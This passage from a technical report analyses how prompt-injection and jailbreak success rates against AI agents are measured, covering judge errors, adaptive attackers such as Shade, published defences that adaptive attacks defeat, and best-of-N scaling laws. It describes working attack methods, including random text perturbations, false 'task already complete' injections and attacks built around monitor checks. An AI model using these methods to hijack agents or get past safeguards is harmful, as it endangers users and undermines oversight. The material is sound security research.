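By the same formula, a developer who did have a representative supply of independent scenarios would need about $3/p$ attempts, all unsuccessful, to show that the rate is below $p$. The times and costs below assume one attempt per second at ten cents each, which is optimistic for an agent that has to read pages and run code.

| Rate to rule out | Attempts needed, with no successes | Time at one per second | Cost at $0.10 each |
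|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 50 minutes | $300 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3.0 million | 35 days | $300,000 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3.0 billion | 95 years | $300 million |
| $2^{-40}$ | 3.3 trillion | 104,000 years | $330 billion |

Designers of cryptographic protocols reach $2^{-40}$ by calculation rather than testing. If one attempt succeeds, the tester needs about 58% more attempts to support the same claim.

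In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied the same arithmetic to aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit has a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

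Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers tend to find first the faults that cause the most failures, so each later fix prevents fewer of them. In their data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure increased 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time increased nearly twelvefold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Ordinary users can safely ignore such a fault, but an attacker who finds it can supply the triggering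 input on purpose.

Every fix also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because it may introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, only another long run without failures can restore confidence. Retraining a model after a successful attack changes far more than correcting one line of code.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception that matters for agents. If a system rarely receives inputs in use but testers can run them quickly, testing can show very low failure rates. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, they calculate that the test would take an expected 16 days. Developers can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so they might reasonably hope to show a rate below $10^{-6}$ for accidental failures. But they would need three million scenarios that differ in ways that matter, and a reliable way to tell whether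 the agent failed in each. Butler and Finelli warn that this checking can take longer than running the program.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently. In that case, two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand times would fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli reject the independence assumption for separately written versions of the same program, and argue that experiments cannot justify it at such low failure rates. The assumption is even less safe against an attacker, who can search for one input that defeats both safeguards.

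### Low rates that come from the method of testing

This section has so far assumed that testers can recognise a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic judges using eight jailbreak methods, three small open models and 50 harmful requests. One method, DeepInception, wraps the request in layers of science fiction. A classifier trained on human preferences found no successes for it in 150 cases, which by the usual formula would put its success rate below 2%. A Qwen3 model, which rated how specific and convincing the answers were, found 56 successes in the same 150 cases, or 37%.

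The classifier was more lenient than Qwen3 on requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, counting 63% as successes while Qwen3 counted 2.7%. A third judge, which counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 96.0%. When the researchers read 50 of these answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Reading the DeepInception answers too would help settle which judge was right about them.

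When a test records no successes, the risk is that the judge missed some. If the judge recognises only a share $t$ of real successes, the bound becomes $3/(tn)$. A judge that misses half of them would raise the cautious bound for auto mode from 4.1% to about 8%.

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked judge models for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted it as successful only if all ten were "harmful". Attack success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. For one attack, raising the judge's temperature (which controls how random its answers are) from 0 to 1 cut the rate under the ten-verdict rule from 86% to 32%.

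Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published rates are inflated, but their rule can also exclude real successes, because a judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Some of the variation also comes from small samples, since one changed verdict in a set of ten prompts moves the rate by ten percentage points.

A tester can also get a low rate by choosing the wrong settings for an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied a method that teaches a model a cipher through examples and then sends a harmful request in that cipher. They tried 36 combinations of settings on the model Mistral-7B, with 100 requests each. The best combination succeeded on 81% of requests, and the average was 16%. Fifteen combinations never succeeded, so a tester who had picked one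 of them could have reported zero successes in 100 attempts and an upper bound of 3% on the success rate.

The best combination's success rate also understated the danger, because different settings worked on different requests. Each of the 100 requests succeeded with at least one of the 36 combinations. On Llama-3.1-8B, a more resistant model, the best combination succeeded on 17% of requests, but at least one combination succeeded on 43%.

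Training a model on a large number of attacks does not protect it if the attacks are near copies of each other. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated tools that learn to write prompt injections, and used the successful injections to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to resist attack. One tool, PISmith, broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. The other, RL-Hammer, broke 33% and collected 4,282. The model trained on PISmith's larger collection was weaker: the best of three new attacks hijacked it on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the paper's four comparisons.

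The likely explanation is that both tools found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already complete, and kept rewording it. Both tools included checks to encourage variety, but RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy these by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He et al. also sorted the attacks by strategy and measured how well each tool's collection, as it grew, accounted for attacks it did not contain. PISmith's collection stopped improving on this measure after about the first fifth of the training run.

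These results come from a small experiment. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the gap was 19 versus 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and that the researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. They were also studying attacks for training, not for measuring a success rate. But duplicates would distort a measurement in the same way as repeated runs of one scenario. If 1,000 attacks are rewordings of ten tricks, and all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, a test without successes contains only ten independent results. The bound is then 26%, rather than the 0.3% calculated by counting every attempt.

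### When are two rates comparable?

People often use attack success rates to decide which of two models is safer, or which of two attacks is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues say such comparisons are valid only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the testers measure both accurately. They liken a common mistake to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate.

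Jailbreak studies often compare attacks that were given different numbers of tries. One published study reported a 31% success rate for plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, with one try each, and up to 88% for elaborate jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the plain requests 50 tries, with a setting that made the answers more varied, and reached 83%. Most of the elaborate methods had scored below 60%, though the figures are not exactly comparable because the judges differed slightly. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on the model Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewords the request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points. When they limited each method to five answers, which also meant cutting the rewording method from five parallel searches to one, it trailed DeepInception by 50 points.

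Judges' error rates differ between real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of responding safely. Two judges often misclassified its safe responses as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to the request, which may cause a model to give rambling answers that a judge wrongly counts as harmful.

The comparison in the auto mode test meets these conditions better than most. Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios, ten times each, against OpenAI's agent, Codex, which used the model GPT-5.6 Sol and its own automatic reviewer. Attacks succeeded 42 times against Codex, a rate of 5.83%, and never against Claude. Since each scenario had only ten runs, the 42 successes must have come from at least five scenarios. If they came from exactly five, and the two agents were equally vulnerable, the chance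 that all five would favour the same agent is one in 16. If they came from ten, it is one in 512. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many scenarios produced the successes, which cannot be determined from the overall rate.

The test left out the safeguards that each company builds into its browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The figures support the claim that Claude resisted these 72 attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did in July 2026, but they don't show which agent would better resist Rehberger's attack.

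## What happens to the rate when the attacker adapts?

In July 2026, 0.56% of the prompt injections in Anthropic's coding test succeeded against Claude Opus 5. In September, 90.93% succeeded on the same 40 scenarios, with at least one success in every scenario. The main difference was the attacker, which the security company Gray Swan had trained for longer.

The attacker is a program called Shade that writes injections, learns which ones work and improves them. It combines search, reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) and ideas from human testers. According to Anthropic's September system card, Gray Swan trained the older version on the 40 test scenarios, but against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then ran the trained attacker against the latest models, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade had therefore never been trained against Opus 5, so the July rate measured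 how well attacks developed on older models worked against a new one.

Gray Swan trained the newer version on a more varied set of attacks, again using the 40 test scenarios. This table shows the September card's results for both versions, excluding the runs with prompt injection probes. The number in brackets is how many of the 40 scenarios the attacker broke at least once.

| Model | Thinking | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
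|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | on | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 3.61% (29) | 84.94% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | on | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 0.15% (4) | 40.30% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | on | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | on | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) |

Even the ranking of models by robustness depends on the attacker. The older attacker succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but the newer one succeeded far more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1. Turning off thinking in Sonnet 5 halved the older attacker's success rate and doubled the newer one's.

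### How much of the rise is due to the attacker?

Some of the successful attacks on "Opus 5" hit Claude Opus 4.8, the older model to which the cybersecurity filter could pass requests. That very probably explains most of the rise from 0.56% to 2.68%, but it cannot explain the rise to 90.93%. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that received a valid response. Anthropic does not give Opus 5's share for the newer attacker, but suppose it was the same. Even if every attack on Opus 4.8 had worked, the attacker would still have needed to succeed against Opus 5 itself in

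$$\frac{90.93 - 57}{100 - 57} \approx 79\%$$

of the remaining attempts. Anthropic confirms that some of the attacks did break Opus 5 directly.

The comparison is cleaner for Sonnet 5, because the filter passed on none of its requests in the older attacker's run. With thinking on, its attack success rate rose about 65-fold when Gray Swan changed the attacker.

A more serious problem is that Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used to test it, so Shade may have learned tricks that work only on those scenarios. Without a test on new ones, nobody can tell how far its success rate would fall elsewhere, and 90.93% is therefore not an estimate of the danger to an ordinary user. The test does show that a working attack existed for each of the 40 scenarios, whereas the July test had found one for only 13.

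The cards' rates "without thinking" are also hard to compare. Gray Swan discovered that earlier runs with that label had left thinking optional for the newest models. In the test on a graphical desktop, Opus 5's rate without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, after the correction. The filter was also passing on some requests by then, so the setting may not account for the whole difference.

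### The requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself

By contrast, in the September card, none of the newer attacker's attempts succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The attacker's reported success rate against Fable 5.1 was 56.87%, but every success came from a request that Opus 4.8 had answered instead.

If the requests had been independent, this would put the true rate for such attacks below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. They came from at most 40 scenarios, though, so the cautious bound is about 7%. The filter also diverted about 64% of the requests before they reached Fable 5.1 because they looked like dangerous cybersecurity work, and those may have included the most effective attacks. Alternatively, Fable 5.1 may be much harder to fool. Running both models on the same requests, with the filter off, would separate these explanations.

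Other tests in the same card show that Fable 5.1 can be attacked successfully. In the browsing test, eight of the 29 successful attacks were against Fable 5.1, and the other 21 came after the session had moved to an older model. Anthropic's staff had developed the browsing attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model several releases older, and reused them. In the desktop test, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, once against Opus 4.8 and once against Fable 5.1.

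All of the successes came from the 64% of requests that reached the older model, Opus 4.8, so the newer attacker must have broken it in about 89% of those attempts. A filter that Anthropic added to prevent one kind of misuse was sending the agent's work to a model that was much easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### A benchmark made from other people's attacks

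Gray Swan also collects attacks from people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan builds its indirect prompt injection benchmark from later competitions of this kind. Participants write injections meant to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. Gray Swan removes duplicates, keeps attacks that worked on several of the target models, and runs this fixed collection on models that were not in the competition. Because the attacks worked on several models, they are stronger than a random sample of submissions, but none of them was written for the model under test.

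In July the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic reported a 2.0% chance that an attacker would break Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September Gray Swan had expanded it to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. If the benchmark weights scenarios equally, and the original 28 still averaged 2.0%, the nine new ones must have averaged

$$\frac{37 \times 4.8\% - 28 \times 2.0\%}{9} \approx 13.5\%.$$

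That would make the new scenarios nearly seven times as dangerous as the old ones. Gray Swan may also have added attacks to the old scenarios, which would make the difference smaller. The set-up changed too. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so some requests went to Opus 4.8. This probably did not cause the increase, because for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, the attacks were no more successful on the requests that an older model answered.

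The rise from 2.0% to 4.8% is small compared with the Shade results, and Opus 5 still did better than the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a rate of 9.2%. But a fixed collection of attacks can make a model look very safe even if another attacker usually breaks it. In Fable 5.1's run on the benchmark, one of 1,653 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, a rate of 0.06%. In Fable 5's run, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 1.13%. The newer Shade attacker, working on a different set of coding scenarios, broke Opus 4.8 about 89% of the time.

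Anthropic reports benchmark results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. Models that were targets usually do worse because participants tailor their attacks to them, so leaving them out makes the comparison between models fairer. It also means that the published rate applies to a model the public has not yet practised attacking, which anyone can do once the developer releases it.

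### Who moves first?

The success rate can depend on whether the attacker or the developer chooses first, even if neither becomes more skilled. For example, one defence might stop every attack of type A but let through 80% of type B, while another does the reverse. If testers announce that they will use type A, the developer can choose the first defence and report a rate of 0%. If the developer has to choose first, the attacker uses whichever type the defence lets through and succeeds 80% of the time.

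More generally, write $s(a,d)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. Then

$$\max_a \min_d s(a,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a s(a,d).$$

On the left, the attacker commits to an attack and the developer responds with the best defence against it. On the right, the developer commits first and the attacker responds. Static tests resemble the left side because their attacks were chosen before the defence was known. The right side describes a released product, as well as a cipher under the cryptographic definition of security.

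*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections using adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers' automated attacks all followed the same loop. A program proposed several candidate attacks, scored each one against the defended model, and used the most promising to produce the next batch. The methods differed in how they produced new candidates. Some used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output and require access to its weights. Others trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, or had one reword and recombine earlier attempts. These techniques already existed, but the researchers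 added computing power and tuned each attack to the defence it targeted.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request, and its developers at Microsoft had reported that it cut the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2%. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds automatically optimised wording to make the model refuse harmful requests.

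Another three defenses retrain the model. Circuit Breakers disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. Its developers had reported an average attack success rate of about 4% on one version of Llama 3, and Nasr and colleagues reached 100%. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for data, and the attacks on MetaSecAlign worked 96% of the time.

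Four more defenses are filters, separate models that screen the input for attacks: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. The attack success rate was 71% against PIGuard and above 90% against each of the others. An attack has to get past the filter and still work on the main model, but the scoring step can reward both at once.

The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to anticipate. Data Sentinel tests whether outside text can distract a model from repeating a secret phrase. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since these must have come from the outside text. The MELON paper reported an attack success rate of 0.24%. Nasr and colleagues reached 76% with an attack that made no use of how MELON works, and 95% with one designed around the extra run.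 Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped the attack in at most a fifth of cases.

Human attackers did even better than the programs. The researchers held an online competition with a $20,000 prize fund, and the more than 500 participants between them broke every scenario.

The defences may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a lot of computing power, and a filter that forces an attacker to use that much may deter many people. But the original papers reported low success rates without estimating how much effort it would take to raise them. Cryptographers do estimate the effort an attack requires, for example $2^{108}$ operations to recover a HAWK-512 key.

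### Earlier defences that failed the same way

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in agents a few months before Nasr and colleagues did. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* tested eight defences, including detectors, rewording the outside text and extra training. They designed an attack for each defence, and each attack succeeded more than half the time. They worked with small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and used the models' gradients, which an outsider attacking Claude or ChatGPT does not have. The study therefore shows that the eight defences fail against an attacker with full access. Shade and the competitions provide better evidence of how much an attacker could do from outside.

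Researchers who study image classifiers had learned this years earlier. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven made the gradients useless to standard attacks without removing the weakness those attacks exploited. With modified attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They did not break the remaining two defences, which trained the classifier on attacks generated against it as it learned.

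Developers responded by testing against adaptive attackers themselves, but they often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 of the later defences they examined, many of which came with such tests. One difficulty is that a defence's designer has usually already fixed every weakness they could think of, but someone else may think of another, as Rehberger did with Claude Code. Readers also learn little about how hard an attacker tried from the label "adaptive", which Anthropic used in its July card for the tests in which Opus 5's rate was 0.56%.

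### Can real attackers practise?

Anthropic objects that its Shade tests assume an unusually powerful attacker. Both cards describe a "deliberately permissive threat model", in which the attacker can optimise against the test scenarios and attempt each one many times. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't do either, because they don't know the details of the target system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. It still considers the newer attacker a useful stress test and plans to make it the main coding benchmark.

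The argument is strongest for a private system. Suppose a bank builds an agent for its own staff, with instructions and tools that outsiders have never seen. An attacker who sends the bank a malicious document has to guess what the agent will be doing when it reads the document, and may learn nothing if the attack fails. The bank would probably notice 200 failed attempts. Shade's 200 attempts at a familiar scenario are a poor model of that situation.

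It is much weaker for a product that anyone can install. An attacker who wants to target users of Claude Code can run it on their own computer, with the same model and default settings, and revise an attack until it works. The failed attempts all happen on the attacker's machine, so the victim sees only the finished version. Rehberger tested his successful attack on auto mode this way. Anthropic can monitor the requests that reach its models and might notice the practice runs, but a few dozen attempts from an ordinary account are hard to tell from normal use.

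An attacker gains nothing by practising against cryptographic protocols that allow only one try, because each session depends on fresh random values. But practising on a copy of an agent can help a lot, because an attack that works nine times in ten on that copy will probably work about as often on a victim's copy with the same settings and a similar task.

The attacker still doesn't know the victim's files, the agent's other tools or the victim's exact request. This matters little for many attacks, because requests to summarise an inbox, read a web page or install a software package are easy to predict.

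The older Shade attacker had less access to Opus 5 than a real attacker would. It practised on earlier Claude models and was run against Opus 5 only in the test, whereas anyone with an account could practise on Opus 5 from the day of its release. "Permissive" therefore fairly describes the information Shade had about the scenarios, but not the information it had about the model. A better test of Anthropic's argument would let the attacker practise on the released product and then give it one attempt at each new scenario.

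A live bug bounty comes fairly close to testing a model against adaptive attackers, since it pays people to attack the current model directly. Anthropic included results from one in earlier system cards, but was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

### When developers train against the attacker

Developers can adapt too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against an opponent that is also learning. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had reached the ceiling on commonly used robustness tests, so those tests no longer showed where the models were weak. The company uses GPT-Red to find vulnerabilities so that it can fix them before wider release.

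Training a model against GPT-Red is probably the most promising way to make it more robust, and it resembles the training that survived in 2018. Afterward, though, a low success rate for GPT-Red shows mainly that the training worked. Only an independent attacker can show whether the model learned to resist injections in general or just the kinds that GPT-Red writes.

Attackers can also move to a route that the developer has protected less well. Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves.

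Attacks delivered through pasted text may make up only a small share of a test, but an attacker who knows the assistant is vulnerable to them can use only those attacks. The attacker still needs the user to copy the text, though people routinely paste emails, error messages and code from strangers into their assistants.

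## How does the chance of success grow with repeated attempts?

An attacker practising on a copy of an agent can make hundreds of attempts before contacting a victim, and someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot can keep asking. How quickly the chance of success grows depends on whether all targets are equally difficult and on how much the attacker learns from each failure.

### Independent attempts at one target

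Suppose that each attempt at a single target succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on the other attempts. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of success, 100 attempts give 63% and 500 give 99.3%. Early attempts each add nearly a full percentage point, while later ones add less because the attacker has probably succeeded already. The chance that every attempt has failed decays exponentially, since each new attempt multiplies it by 0.99.

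### Why the average rate gives the wrong answer

In the July 2026 browsing test of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

$$1-(1-0.037)^{10} \approx 31\%,$$

or about 40 scenarios. The attacker actually broke 11, which is 8.5%.

The formula fails here because 3.70% is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose an attack works half the time on one of ten targets and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts at each target will break 40% of them, but they can break at most 10%. As long as attempts are independent, using the average always overestimates success in such cases, because $1-(1-p)^k$ rises more and more slowly as $p$ increases, and the extra successes at easy targets don't make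 up for the missing ones at hard targets.

The size of the error shows how unevenly the successes are distributed. The table applies the formula to several of Anthropic's July results, all with thinking turned on and without extra safeguards.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempt-level rate | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios broken in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 8.5% |
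| Sonnet 5, browsing | 10 | 0.93% | 9% | 7.0% |
| Mythos 5, browsing | 10 | 29.7% | 97% | 55% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, desktop | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula is nearly right for Sonnet 5, because the 12 or so successful attacks against it were spread over nine scenarios. Four times as many attacks succeeded against Opus 5, but in only two more scenarios. Opus 5 therefore looks far more vulnerable than Sonnet 5 when browsing if we count successful attempts, although the two are close in the number of scenarios where an attack succeeded.

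The roughly 48 successes against Opus 5 all came from 11 scenarios, where about 43% of attempts succeeded. If those scenarios were equally vulnerable, three attempts at any one of them would succeed at least once about four times in five. The 3.70% average therefore understates the risk to a user whose task resembles one of them. The concentration is better news for the developer, since fixing those 11 scenarios would remove every success in the test.

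More attempts would probably have broken some of the other 118 scenarios. For any one of them, ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26% per attempt.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking and the power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly made random changes to each of 159 harmful requests, scrambling letters, switching capitals and adding typing errors. They stopped when the model gave a harmful answer or after 10,000 versions of the request. The attack needs no skill and no access to the model's weights. Trying a hundred versions of each request on GPT-4o cost nine dollars in total and produced harmful answers to half the requests.

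Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only one request (0.6%) when asked each once in plain form. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and to 78% with 10,000. The model is now well out of date, but later researchers have built on the shape of this growth curve.

If all the requests had been equally difficult, 41% after 100 attempts would imply a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and 10,000 attempts would have broken every request. In fact 22% survived. Hughes and colleagues found that the results for most models roughly followed a power law,

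$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b},$$

where ASR is the share of requests broken within $N$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Once most requests have been broken, the left side is close to the share still unbroken. A curve through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has $b \approx 0.28$. Ten times as many attempts would then reduce the left side by only about half, and a success rate of 95% would take roughly three million attempts per request.

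In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how this slow growth can occur even though each request separately follows the exponential formula. After $k$ attempts on each request, an attacker has broken most of those with a per-attempt success probability well above $1/k$ and few of those with one well below it. The share still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with probabilities below $1/k$.

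An exact example is a set of targets whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share that survives $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

After nine attempts, 10% of the targets survive, after 99, 1%, and after 999, 0.1%. If every attempt on every target had the average success probability of 50%, fewer than 0.1% would survive ten attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears exactly when the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. The even spread is the case $b=1$. A smaller $b$ means more targets are extremely hard, so success grows more slowly. The result also explains an exception in the Best-of-N results, where success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request had worked on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so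 no group of very hard requests slowed the curve.

### Can a small test predict a large attack?

Testers can rarely make 10,000 attempts at every request, so several groups have tried to extrapolate from smaller tests. Putting each request's measured success rate into the formula separately is the obvious method, but if all 100 attempts at a request fail, its measured rate is zero, and the formula then gives a zero chance of success for any number of attempts.

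Feng and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They estimate both from the number of successes at each request. For large $N$ the share of unbroken requests then falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, so a result after $n$ attempts gives a forecast for $N$:

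$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If attackers break 70% of requests within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 88%. A larger $\alpha$ means faster growth. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, which contradicts their own theorem.)

Tests of the new forecasting method covered three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6%, while the new method predicted 89.4% and the obvious method 77.2%.

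The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. With one attempt per request, random text changes succeeded less often against GPT-4.1-mini than ADV-LLM did, a model trained to write jailbreaks. By 15 attempts, random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and by 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that growth follows a fixed power law. In attacks on small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli assumes that the logarithm of a request's success probability follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. With this assumption, a fit to at most 100 altered versions of each request predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and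 colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

The main judge in this study was poor. When people checked its verdicts on one model, only 14% of the answers it had flagged were harmful. Biroli's forecasts were as accurate with a stricter judge, though, so the shape of the curve may be more reliable than the success rates it shows.

If the exponent keeps rising, forecasts that hold it fixed will tend to be too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a developer. The earlier results fit this. Feng and colleagues' forecast was too low in nine of twelve comparisons, and Hughes and colleagues consistently underestimated the final rate for the models that attackers broke most often.

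A developer may also want to know about attacks nobody has tried yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous the worst of 90,000 prompts would be from samples as small as 100 to 1,000 prompts. For each sampled prompt, they calculated the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, even when that probability was far too small to show up in ordinary testing. They then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of prompts.

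The forecasting method assumes that $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the worst prompt's probability of success, falls as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose $p$ is $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%, for the worst of 100 prompts and $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, for the worst of 1,000. Ten times as many prompts halved the exponent, so the method forecasts $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%, for the worst of 10,000. A test that sampled one answer from each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have found no successful attacks.

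In tests on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough for an early warning but not for a guarantee. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same source as earlier ones and that attackers don't adapt. In the September coding test, the older Shade attacker had a 2.68% success rate against Opus 5 and the newer one had a 90.93% rate, which no extrapolation from the older attacker's rate could have predicted.

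### From polynomial to exponential growth

Success grows slowly under a power law because some requests are almost impossible to break. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that a strong attack can remove this obstacle. They call the attack prompt injection, but in this report's terms it is a jailbreak, because the attacker adds a specially crafted string to their own harmful request. They generated the strings with two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, and their targets included small Llama and OLMo models.

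Without the added strings, the share of requests that survived $k$ attempts fell roughly as a power of $k$. With them, it could fall exponentially. The researchers explain both cases with one formula. Let $u$ be the lowest success probability that any request approaches. For large $k$, the surviving share is about

$$C\,k^{-\nu}\,(1-u)^k,$$

where $C$ and $\nu$ are constants. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $u$ is zero and only the power law remains. If the added string gives even the hardest request a 5% chance of working, the last factor alone reduces the surviving share to 0.6% after 100 attempts.

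The derivation assumes that samples are independent and that the share of requests close to the hardest follows its own power law. Llama-3.2-3B showed a clear departure from the power law under attack, but a stronger model that the researchers call GPT-Turbo-4.5 did not.

Biroli offers a less alarming explanation of the exponential curves. Any test has a finite list of requests, one of which is the hardest. Once attackers have broken nearly all the others, the curve describes only that request, and a single request always follows the exponential formula. In Biroli's data, the change to an exponential curve came later when the list was longer. The added strings could still have a real effect, since they make the hard requests easier, but Biroli's explanation makes an exponential curve in one benchmark weak evidence about requests outside it.

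### When failed attempts are informative

The attacker described so far learns nothing from failed attempts. In a game of twenty questions, a player who can only ask "Is it this one?" may need a million guesses to find one object among a million, but 20 questions are enough if each answer halves the list. The forger who timed a server's checks of an authentication code had the same kind of advantage.

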